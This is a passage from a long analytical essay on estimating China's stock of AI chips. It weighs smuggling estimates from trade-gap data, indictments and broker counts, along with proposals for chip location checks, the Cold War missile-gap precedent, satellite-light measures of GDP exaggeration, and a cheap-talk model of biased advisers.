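A national total is much harder to get this way. Horinger's 81,000 H100e is less than 5% of the 1.82 million that ChinaTalk's entries imply for chips inside China at the end of 2025. After a broad search of China's main data-centre hubs, Cottier and Bye thought only two other sites were likely to match or slightly exceed it. If ChinaTalk's total is right, most of China's chips must be in smaller data centres or in large ones that nobody has identified. An analyst has to know where to look to find these in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check on public lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy and completeness.

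### Mirror trade statistics

When goods cross a border, the exporting and importing countries each record the trade, and a large difference between their records may be a sign of smuggling. The economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei used such "mirror statistics" in 2004 to study tax evasion. For each type of product, they compared the exports to China that Hong Kong recorded with the imports from Hong Kong that China recorded:

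gap = ln(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − ln(imports recorded by China)

Chinese importers paid tax on what they declared, while exporters in Hong Kong had little reason to lie. Fisman and Wei found that the gap between the two sides' reports was larger for products with higher Chinese taxes. Each extra percentage point of tax was associated with about 3% more evasion. Poor record-keeping could have produced a gap, but it would not explain why the gap grew with the tax rate.

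In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. US export controls give the exporter a motive to hide the trade. A Chinese importer who declares the servers breaks no Chinese law, so China's figure is probably more accurate.

The difference is $3.2 billion. Other trade statistics imply a price of about $400,000 per eight-chip server, so that sum would buy 8,000 servers with 64,000 chips. Those chips would provide 64,000 H100e if they were all H100s and 160,000 if they were all B200s, or between 10% and 24% of Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

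The gap could also have innocent causes. Customs offices generally record imports by the country that made the goods, but exports by the destination known when the goods leave. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and sells it through Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia makes many servers. TrendForce (2025) cites a report that Taiwan's Wiwynn has mass-produced server racks in Johor since 2023 and that Supermicro's new capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Many such servers contain no restricted chips and can lawfully go to China.

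Classification is another possible cause. A single customs heading, 8471, covers everything from cheap laptops to Nvidia's most expensive servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Two customs offices might put the same machine in different subcategories. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but neither could account for a sixfold difference.

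An analyst could separate these explanations by testing whether the gap varies with incentives, as Fisman and Wei did. If smuggling caused the gap, it should be wider for servers than for ordinary computers and should have grown when Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025. If indirect routes caused it, Malaysia's recorded server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong should be large enough to account for it.

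A seizure in June 2026 shows how smuggling can produce such a gap. According to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026), customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 AI servers declared as computer parts. If the servers had left for China, Malaysia would not have recorded them as server exports, but China might well have recorded them as server imports.

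Researchers can also search for individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, found records of 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, together worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The 50 shipments are worth about 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. Shipment records are much stronger evidence of particular deliveries than the gap is, but they give almost no idea of the total trade.

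### Company filings and chip teardowns

Epoch AI starts with the revenue in Nvidia's and AMD's public filings and divides it among their chip models. This works well for lawful sales to China but cannot reveal smuggling, because Nvidia may accurately report a sale to a Malaysian cloud company even if the chips later go to Shenzhen.

Comparing sales or import records with an inventory can expose such losses. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, the customer Nvidia no longer supplies, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed about 86,000. Nvidia would have preferred to find them all, so it is unlikely to have undercounted on purpose. But the missing 50,000 could have been in storage or at other sites, and Epoch models the number that reached China as anywhere from none to all of them.

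Filings are less useful for counting Chinese chips. Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, publishes no count. Several smaller chipmakers publish sales figures or plan to list their shares, and ChinaTalk expects their prospectuses to improve the estimates. Some of the counts it used were already old. For example, its figure of about 53,000 chips for the Shanghai company Iluvatar stops in June 2025.

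A teardown can show who made a chip even if the seller doesn't disclose it. A laboratory opens the package, photographs the silicon under a microscope and compares its features with those of chips from known factories. TechInsights' discovery of foreign parts in the 910C was therefore much better evidence about Huawei's suppliers than any company statement. But tearing down a few chips doesn't reveal how many Huawei made, and those chips may come from old stock. Buying and opening new 910Cs every few months could show when Huawei began to replace its foreign dies and memory with Chinese ones.

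### Two routes to the smuggled total

A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China, usually through a broker. Epoch AI estimated smuggling from both ends of this route so it could check one estimate against the other.

The diversion estimate starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. Two cases account for almost 90% of the compute in those sources.

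| Alleged diversion | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | about 111,000 |
| Ten other cases | about 30,000 |
| Total | about 282,000 |

Some of these chips may never have reached China, so Epoch discounted the allegations. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers had arrived, allowed for anything from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips, and assumed that reports were about 80% accurate overall. Taking the middle of each range gives a rough version of the result:

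(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

The next step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected, by dividing by the share that investigators and journalists have found.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch's full simulation gives about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the rough version nearly reproduces that range, so this assumption accounts for most of the uncertainty.

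There is little evidence for any particular detection rate. Epoch AI chose a central value of about 25%, partly because researchers estimate that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argued that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than many other illicit trades, since catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The difference affects only the low end of the smuggling estimate.

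The resale estimate multiplies the number of brokers in China by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips the following month. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 brokers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each normally selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added about a fifth for chips that users import without a broker. The result was about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

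The two central estimates differ by about a third, which is close for such uncertain methods. A resale estimate of 50,000 would have meant that at least one method was badly wrong. Epoch averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion one, and got 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined range is narrower than either original range. Averaging narrows a range because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but they cancel less if both estimates share errors. Five cases appear in both of Epoch's databases. The Financial Times also found many Supermicro products on the Chinese black market in 2025, and some of them may have been the servers in the later indictment. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the combined range.

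The three published smuggling estimates are not independent of one another either. Epoch AI based its resale method on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024. If CNAS misjudged the number of chips per broker, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

Much of the evidence used in these models also comes from people with something to gain. A broker who tells a reporter about an order for 2,000 chips may be trying to seem well connected. Officials and competitors choose what to leak. Prosecutors choose cases they can prove and prefer defendants they can arrest, so schemes run entirely from outside the United States may be less likely to appear in court. Prosecutors also decide when to announce a case. Epoch AI notes the long gap between BIS's hold on Supermicro's shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer and the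 indictment that made the allegations public.

One such decision, the Supermicro indictment, raised the lower limit in ChinaTalk's simulation for 2025, which raised its central estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The servers had moved months earlier, but if prosecutors had waited another year, the published estimate would have stayed lower until then. The size of the jump also suggests that the original simulation allowed too little for large schemes that had not yet come to light.

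Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. His admission is credible because it helps supporters of tighter controls, but it does not help to choose between the estimates of 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e.

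### Estimating compute from demand

Nick Corvino's estimate for ChinaTalk is based on demand for compute rather than chip counts. He first added up the compute needed to run chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generators and surveillance, and got 237,000 H100e running continuously. Business customers were the largest group, at about 50,000 H100e. He based that figure on OpenAI's disclosures about its own customers and a guess that Chinese demand was 40% of American demand. The 300 million most casual chatbot users together needed only about 1,000 H100e. He was least sure about the 45,000 H100e he assigned to surveillance, military and industrial systems.

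Chips that serve users are often idle, for example at night, so Corvino assumed that they work 55% of the time:

237,000 / 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e

For training, he estimated that Chinese organisations use 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumed that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours:

298,000,000 / 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

Together these make about 558,000 H100e, which he treated as the minimum China could need. To allow for chips in transit, in reserve or in unfinished clusters, he divided by 20%:

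558,000 / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

This matched Aqib Zakaria's supply-side total. The two compared results only after finishing their calculations, so neither could have adjusted his figures to fit the other's.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Around his central value, each percentage point changes the result by about 140,000 H100e. Two unrelated estimates, each with its probability spread evenly on a log scale between 1.9 and 4.8 million, would come within 10% of each other by chance about one time in five.

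Corvino also misapplies the 20%, which ChinaTalk defines as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are running at a given moment. By that definition, he should have divided only the compute in use, which is 237,000 H100e for serving users and an average of about 34,000 for training. That would give a total of 1.4 million. He instead divided the 558,000, which already includes idle chips. His total is right only if four fifths of China's chips are not in service at all, which is a much stronger assumption than that they are idle at a given moment.

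The two totals may not cover the same chips either. Zakaria's includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, while Corvino describes his as China's total stock of AI chips. If Corvino's figure means only chips that China owns, it should be compared with Zakaria's 1.82 million for chips inside China, and those figures don't match.

This estimate also uses a party's own figure. Corvino based his training estimate on the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 and raised them by half because he believed Chinese labs had strong incentives to understate their compute. The checks on V3's parameters and training text give no sign of such a large understatement. Removing the adjustment would lower his total by no more than about 8%, so the adjustment matters far less than the 20%. The demand-side estimate makes a tenfold error in the supply-side total unlikely, but it cannot settle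 whether China has access to 1.5 million or 4 million H100e.

### Rules that would create better evidence

Governments and chipmakers could collect much better evidence than outsiders can. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) discusses the difficulty of getting detailed data under existing law and includes a draft rule that would require notifications about AI chips. Most recent proposals concern where chips are or who rents them.

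Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a way to check a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time for the round trip limits how far away the chip can be:

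maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A server in Singapore might get a reply from a chip in nearby Johor in two or three milliseconds, while a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip fail the location test.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location-verification software would cost less than $1 million to develop and its servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small next to Nvidia's revenue. Developers have already built a basic version for the H100. But an adversary could take over a trusted server or use very fast private connections to make a chip seem closer than it is. The method also works only when a chip is running and connected, so it would miss chips in transit or in a warehouse, such as the H200s piling up in Hong Kong. Voltgrid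 News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that the location would be accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but perhaps not Hong Kong from Shenzhen.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS could pick chips at random by serial number and require their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If 10% of a company's chips were missing, a random request for 30 would include at least one missing chip 96% of the time. For estimating smuggling, the larger benefit is that analysts would not have to guess the detection rate. If BIS requested 1,000 random chips from across a region and 50 never arrived, it could estimate that about 5% of the region's chips were missing, but it would not know how many of those were in China.

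Operators already know how to remove faulty chips, but BIS would need a central register of who owns each chip, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a forged serial number. The register would also miss any chip that nobody had entered. International inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because they concentrated on declared facilities.

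In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some form of location check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. The combined bill had not yet become law. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

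How much the act would improve the evidence depends on how the Commerce Department applies it. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would let companies comply through facility inspections, location signals or their own statements. If companies could comply just by stating where their chips were, outsiders would still depend on their word.

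The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Foster has an interest in the act's success, but his account became more believable on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia gave no start date. The industry's technical objection now looks weak, though concerns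 about evasion remain.

Better evidence about remote access would have to come from the companies that rent out chips. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed making US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities, and ChinaTalk wants Washington to put that rule into effect. Licence applications under the November 2026 rule on remote access will give BIS some information. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), data centres already above the rule's threshold have until 17 February 2027. Smaller suppliers do not have to apply, however many there are.

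Audits could fill part of this gap. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report how much compute each large customer has used:

operations = peak speed per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Providers know from their bills how many chips a customer used and for how many hours, and they can estimate utilisation if they don't measure it. A customer could stay below a reporting threshold by spreading its work across several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They acknowledge that such audits would be relatively invasive. Zakaria, who also supports more reporting, warned in ChinaTalk about the risks to customers' privacy and the legal risks for providers.

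Nvidia may learn who rents from neoclouds before the government does. Faisal cites a report by The Information that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. If the report is right, Nvidia, which has a large financial interest in the export rules, could end up with the most complete record of Chinese renting outside the big American clouds. BIS could ask for the lists and publish totals without naming customers, but it already keeps the details of export filings confidential for commercial and security reasons.

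## Have analysts measured and corrected such bias before?

Between 1957 and 1961, US intelligence agencies greatly overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had, until satellite photographs and other new evidence corrected them. Rival agencies had argued for years without noticing an error they all shared. In 2022 the economist Luis Martinez used satellite images to estimate how much autocracies exaggerate their economic growth. His method can estimate the size of a bias, but it needs data that nobody yet has for AI compute.

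### From a bomber gap to a missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. That December, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). Critics of President Eisenhower compared such figures with American plans for far fewer missiles and warned of a "missile gap".

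The December estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, "arbitrarily" defined 500 missiles as a substantial capability and then judged when the Soviets could reach that number. The figure was not derived from evidence of production. In a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces it to an earlier scare about bombers. American attachés had counted 28 Bison bombers at a Moscow air display in 1955. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, and by 1956 the intelligence agencies were predicting 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

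CIA economists disproved that forecast with the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. They saw tail numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19. The factory was therefore building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, and its output was about half the official estimate. But the agencies still believed the Soviets wanted a force large enough to destroy America's bomber bases. Kaplan says Air Force analysts replaced "bombers" with "missiles" and kept the figure of 500.

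Evidence about missiles was much poorer. The CIA (1961) acknowledged that its bomber figures rested mainly on good production data, while its missile figures relied far more on indirect evidence and ideas about Soviet military thinking. Analysts also calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need for a first strike, but the answers varied too much to be useful. Nick Corvino's demand-side estimate of Chinese compute has a similar weakness, because the stock is again inferred from what its owner would need.

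### What each service forecast

The agencies combined their views in National Intelligence Estimates, in which any agency could record a dissent. The February 1960 figures below come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). The August 1960 figures come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Bird and Bird give the June 1961 figures and the later count. The last estimate comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

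| Date of estimate | Agency | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140 to 200 | 350 to 450 |
| | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| | Army and Navy | about 140 | no separate figure |
| August 1960 | CIA director | 150 | 400 |
| | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50 to 100 | 150 to 300 |
| | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
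| | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100 to 200 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10 to 25 (in September) | 75 to 125 |
| | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later count | | 4 | 91 |

The dissents matched the services' interests. A large Soviet force justified more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they gained if the threat looked smaller. A CIA history reprinted by Bird and Bird says the August 1960 estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, which supported the short-term interests of the services that wrote them.

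Budget interests do not fully explain the estimates, however. Kaplan writes that the Army and Navy forecast only 50 missiles for mid-1961 in the February 1960 estimate, but the declassified text gives about 140. The figure of 50 appeared in August. The two services had the same budget interests in both months, but the evidence had changed. In April a working group had finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites and had confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. The Army argued, correctly, that the failure to find sites was itself evidence and that dismissing it led to overestimates. Meanwhile, the State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not buy missiles, expected more Soviet launchers than the CIA director did.

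Every forecast made in 1960 was also too high. For mid-1961, the August forecasts ranged from 50 to 200, and the true number was 4. Any estimate between the Air Force's and its rivals' would have been at least 12 times too high. Adjusting for the Air Force's known tendency would not have fixed this. Its August forecast for mid-1963 was 700, or 1.75 times the CIA director's, but scaling it down to his 400 would still have left it more than four times the later count. Comparing interested parties' forecasts can show how their biases differ but not whether they share an error.

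Analysts outside the government could be misled even when they tried to be careful. Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the Air Force, tested their conclusions against Soviet attacks with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, and thought these lower numbers were more than reasonable. But after 1958 they received estimates only from the Air Force and its bomber command, and did not know that other agencies had forecast only 50 missiles. The three published estimates of chip smuggling could have a similar problem, since they all draw on the same early work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

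### A premier's boast and a manufacturer's complaint

In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". In a paper that June, the CIA accepted this as fact. The August 1960 estimate still said that series production had probably begun in early 1959, though it noted there was no direct evidence of the rate. The US Army objected that the Soviets might have made only enough missiles for testing.

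Some of Khrushchev's claims were more careful than they sounded. He said in 1957 that the Soviet Union had "outstripped" the United States in developing intercontinental missiles. But the CIA (1960) noticed that when he described what could strike America, he also listed submarine missiles and "other means". Horelick and Rush (1965), in *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, treated such claims as part of an attempt to deceive the West for political gain.

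The American company Convair, which made the Atlas missile, also had a reason to believe in a large Soviet force, because it would probably win more orders if the Soviets were ahead. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, told Senator Stuart Symington, a leading critic of Eisenhower's defence policy, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. An investigation found no evidence of more than the six intercontinental tests the CIA had counted, and suggested that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles. If so, they had made the same kind of mistake as someone who counts Huawei's dies as finished chips.

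Lanphier also made a good argument. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use, so a count of six tests was inconsistent with a forecast of 100 missiles within a year or two. He concluded that the CIA had missed some tests, but over the following months the CIA's analysts came to accept that the forecast was wrong instead. Lanphier's commercial interest was a reason to check his count of the tests, but it did not affect whether the two official numbers were consistent.

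### What new observation settled

The hardest task was to show that the Soviets had deployed very few missiles, because that required searching almost everywhere a launch site could be. American U-2 spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, which ended the flights. That August, the first fully successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

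By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely. They also had records of missile tests and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who said that Khrushchev was bluffing. Their new estimate was 10 to 25 launchers. They concluded that the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while developing better ones. Earlier analysts had based their estimates on what the Soviets could build, without considering that they might choose to wait. Forecasts of Huawei's output that consider only its capacity to make dies can go wrong similarly, although a memory shortage, rather than a choice to wait, limited Huawei.

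The photographs supported the earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The new forecast of 75 to 125 intercontinental launchers for mid-1963 proved correct. Only the Air Force kept to a higher figure for mid-1961, about 50 launchers, because it thought such a reliable missile must have been deployed in substantial numbers. But even the Air Force, the agency with the most to lose, had lowered its figure in response to the new evidence, from at least 120 three months earlier.

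### How far the comparison holds

In both the missile gap and the dispute over Chinese compute, the weaker side boasted and some people on the stronger side gained by believing it. Convair had a commercial reason to describe the Soviet missile force as large, and Nvidia has one to describe Huawei as strong. But Convair stood to sell weapons to counter the Soviets, while Nvidia wants permission to sell to Huawei's customers.

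Chinese sources also do not all exaggerate. Khrushchev spoke for a single state that wanted to look strong. China's ministries and chipmakers often want the same, but its laboratories have reasons to hide restricted chips. Discounting all Chinese claims would therefore correct some figures and make others less accurate.

The largest difference between counting Soviet missiles and counting Chinese chips is that the missile sites were visible in photographs. Soviet intercontinental missiles needed large launch sites near railways, and the sites resembled the test range that analysts already knew. Chips sit inside buildings, and analysts could estimate the number at Huawei's Horinger campus from photographs only with the help of sales estimates. The missile question was also easier because analysts had to distinguish about 4 launchers from 200, a fifty-fold difference. The rival figures for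 Huawei's output in 2025 differed by a factor of five, as do the two ends of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, and evidence good enough to settle the missile question may be too crude to resolve differences this small.

### Measuring exaggeration with night-time lights

Governments can inflate their economic statistics much more easily than they can change how bright their countries look from space. Richer places generally use more light at night. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* cites North Korea's darkness as a sign that governments rarely put up lamps just to look prosperous.

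Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, asked whether the same growth in light goes with more reported economic growth in autocracies than in democracies. He used satellite data for 1992 to 2013 from 184 countries, and ratings of political freedom from the organisation Freedom House, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*. In simplified form, the relationship he estimated is:

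reported growth = a + b × growth in lights + c × (growth in lights × autocracy)

Here "autocracy" is 0 for a democracy and 1 for an autocracy. In a democracy, b is the percentage growth usually reported with each 1% of extra light, and c is how much more an autocracy reports for the same light. Suppose 10% more light goes with 3% reported growth in democracies and 4.05% in autocracies. Then b is 0.3, c is 0.105, and autocracies report 35% more growth than democracies do for the same increase in light.

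Martinez found that autocracies overstate their economic growth by 35%, so one whose economy really grows by 2% reports about 2.7%. To correct a reported growth rate, an analyst should divide it by 1.35, which lowers it by about 26%. Subtracting 35% would lower it too much. The exaggeration also compounds, so after 20 years of reporting 2.7% instead of 2%, a country would claim an economy about 15% larger than the real one. Similarly, exaggerating how much compute is added each year would leave the reported stock too large long after the reporting became honest.

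A larger c does not by itself prove dishonesty, because the relationship between light and output might be different in autocracies. Martinez therefore checked whether the gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), reported that it was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he also found the excess growth in government spending and public investment, which outsiders cannot easily check, but not in foreign trade, which other countries also record. Differences in how economies use light would not easily produce that pattern.

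### Objections to the lights

The most serious objection is that the link between light and growth differs from country to country. Roger (2018), in *Blinded by the Light?*, found so much variation that using a single slope for all countries is hard to justify. Martinez allowed for many differences between countries, including their economic structure and level of development, and the gap remained. But estimates that let the slope differ by country are markedly smaller, so the evidence that exaggeration exists is stronger than the evidence for the 35% figure.

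The satellite data also had faults. Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson list blurring, a lack of calibration and "top-coding", where the sensor cannot record brightness above a maximum. Once a city centre reaches that maximum, its economy can keep growing while its measured light stays the same. If this happened more often in autocracies, accurately reported growth there would look exaggerated. Newer satellites do not have these faults, but Martinez's study period ended just as their data became available.

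The method also measures autocracies against democracies, which have some incentive to exaggerate too. If democracies do exaggerate, the true overstatement in autocracies is larger than 35%. The result is an average across many countries, so it does not show how much China exaggerates, let alone how much a Chinese ministry exaggerates computing power.

### What could play the part of the lights?

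Nobody appears to have published a similar calibration for AI compute. It would need many reported figures, a physical measure that the reporters do not control, and a comparison group whose reports are known to be accurate. Electricity use, cooling equipment and memory imports could each serve as the physical measure.

Electricity is the closest equivalent to light, because AI chips need it and operators have to pay for it. An analyst could compare the compute each Chinese province reports with the power its AI data centres use. A province that reported unusually high compute per megawatt would deserve a closer look, especially if it was competing for a national ranking.

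This is difficult because chips differ greatly in efficiency. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 2 per B200, a megawatt of B200s provides 75% more H100e than a megawatt of H100s. That difference is more than twice the exaggeration Martinez found, so a province with newer chips could easily look dishonest. Roger's objection to the lights would be stronger here, unless the analyst knew which chips each province had.

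Cooling equipment is visible from above, but Epoch AI's estimate of a cooling unit's capacity can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. This may matter less when an analyst averages many sites, because random errors shrink. If the factor of two is a 90% range, about 16 sites in each group would be enough to separate a group that overstated its compute by 35% from one that reported accurately, by two standard errors. Differences between chips would raise the number of sites needed, but the main obstacle is that operators seldom publish how much compute each site has.

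Memory supply can be tied more closely to output for one Huawei chip, the 910C, because every 910C needs the same number of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks. South Korean export records could help show whether enough stacks had reached China to make the number of chips Huawei claimed. These records have become less useful since Washington restricted HBM, because later imports may have been smuggled and the 950PR does not need imported HBM.

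None of the three measures has a comparison group. Martinez could treat democracies' statistics as broadly reliable, but American cloud companies seldom disclose which chips are in which building, so their disclosures cannot yet serve as a baseline for honest reporting. China has also published too few figures. Martinez had up to 22 years of data for each country, while China's published totals for AI compute cover little more than a year and may have switched numerical precision in that time.

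Even good data would help only with parties that publish numbers, because the method compares a claim with a physical trace. It could test a province that claims 150 exaflops, but not a laboratory that says nothing about its smuggled chips. China's National Data Administration could give outsiders much of what they need to test the provinces' claims by publishing its national monitoring system's readings for each site, along with the electricity used.

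## How can an analyst adjust a figure for the interest of its source?

Nobody has measured how far any party misstates Chinese AI compute, so an analyst correcting for bias has to assume how large it is. A wrong assumption can make the figure less accurate. Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from a biased speaker, why simply subtracting the bias fails, and when listening to two opposed speakers helps.

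### What a biased adviser can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows a fact and a decision-maker who must act on it. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check it. The paper proves that when their interests differ, the adviser can credibly reveal only a range that contains the truth, not its exact value.

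A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple case. The truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision-maker wants to choose the true number, the adviser wants a number higher by a bias b, and both know b. Suppose b is 0.1 and the truth is 0.5. If the decision-maker believed every claim, the adviser would say 0.6. Subtracting 0.1 from every claim would not help, because the adviser would expect this and say 0.7.

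The two can still communicate if the adviser says only "low" or "high". Call the border between low and high x. On hearing "low", the decision-maker chooses the middle of the low range, x/2. On hearing "high", the choice is the middle of the high range, (x + 1)/2. An adviser who sees that the truth is exactly x must like both choices equally, or the border would shift. The adviser's preferred number, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

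x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (x + 1)/2]

x = ½ − 2b

At a bias of 0.1 the border is 0.3, so the adviser can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the decision-maker chooses 0.15 or 0.65. A smaller bias allows finer distinctions. At 0.05 there are three ranges, with borders at about 0.13 and 0.47. At 0.25 or more the low range disappears, and the adviser's statements carry no information.

Suppose that Huawei's yearly output could be anything up to 1 million chips, and that an adviser wants officials to act as if it were 100,000 higher than it is. Officials can learn from the adviser's figure only whether output is above or below 300,000, however exact the figure sounds. If the adviser wanted them to overestimate by 250,000, they could learn nothing from the figure.

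The low range is 0.3 wide, narrower than the high range at 0.7. An adviser who wants a high number is rarely tempted to say "low" falsely, so "low" is the more informative message. The widths are reversed for an adviser who wants a low number.

Two of the model's assumptions rarely hold in Washington. Congress does not know exactly how much Nvidia would like it to overestimate Huawei, and Nvidia can lose credibility by exaggerating. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* concerns speakers who can lie but face a penalty for it. They fall between Crawford and Sobel's adviser, who can lie without penalty, and the sellers in disclosure theory, who can withhold facts but cannot misreport them. Most claims about Chinese chips come from speakers in this middle group. Their exact numbers can be more informative than they would be if lying had no penalty, but an analyst who announces a fixed discount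 for one party still gives that party a reason to inflate its next figure.

### When rivals bring out the truth

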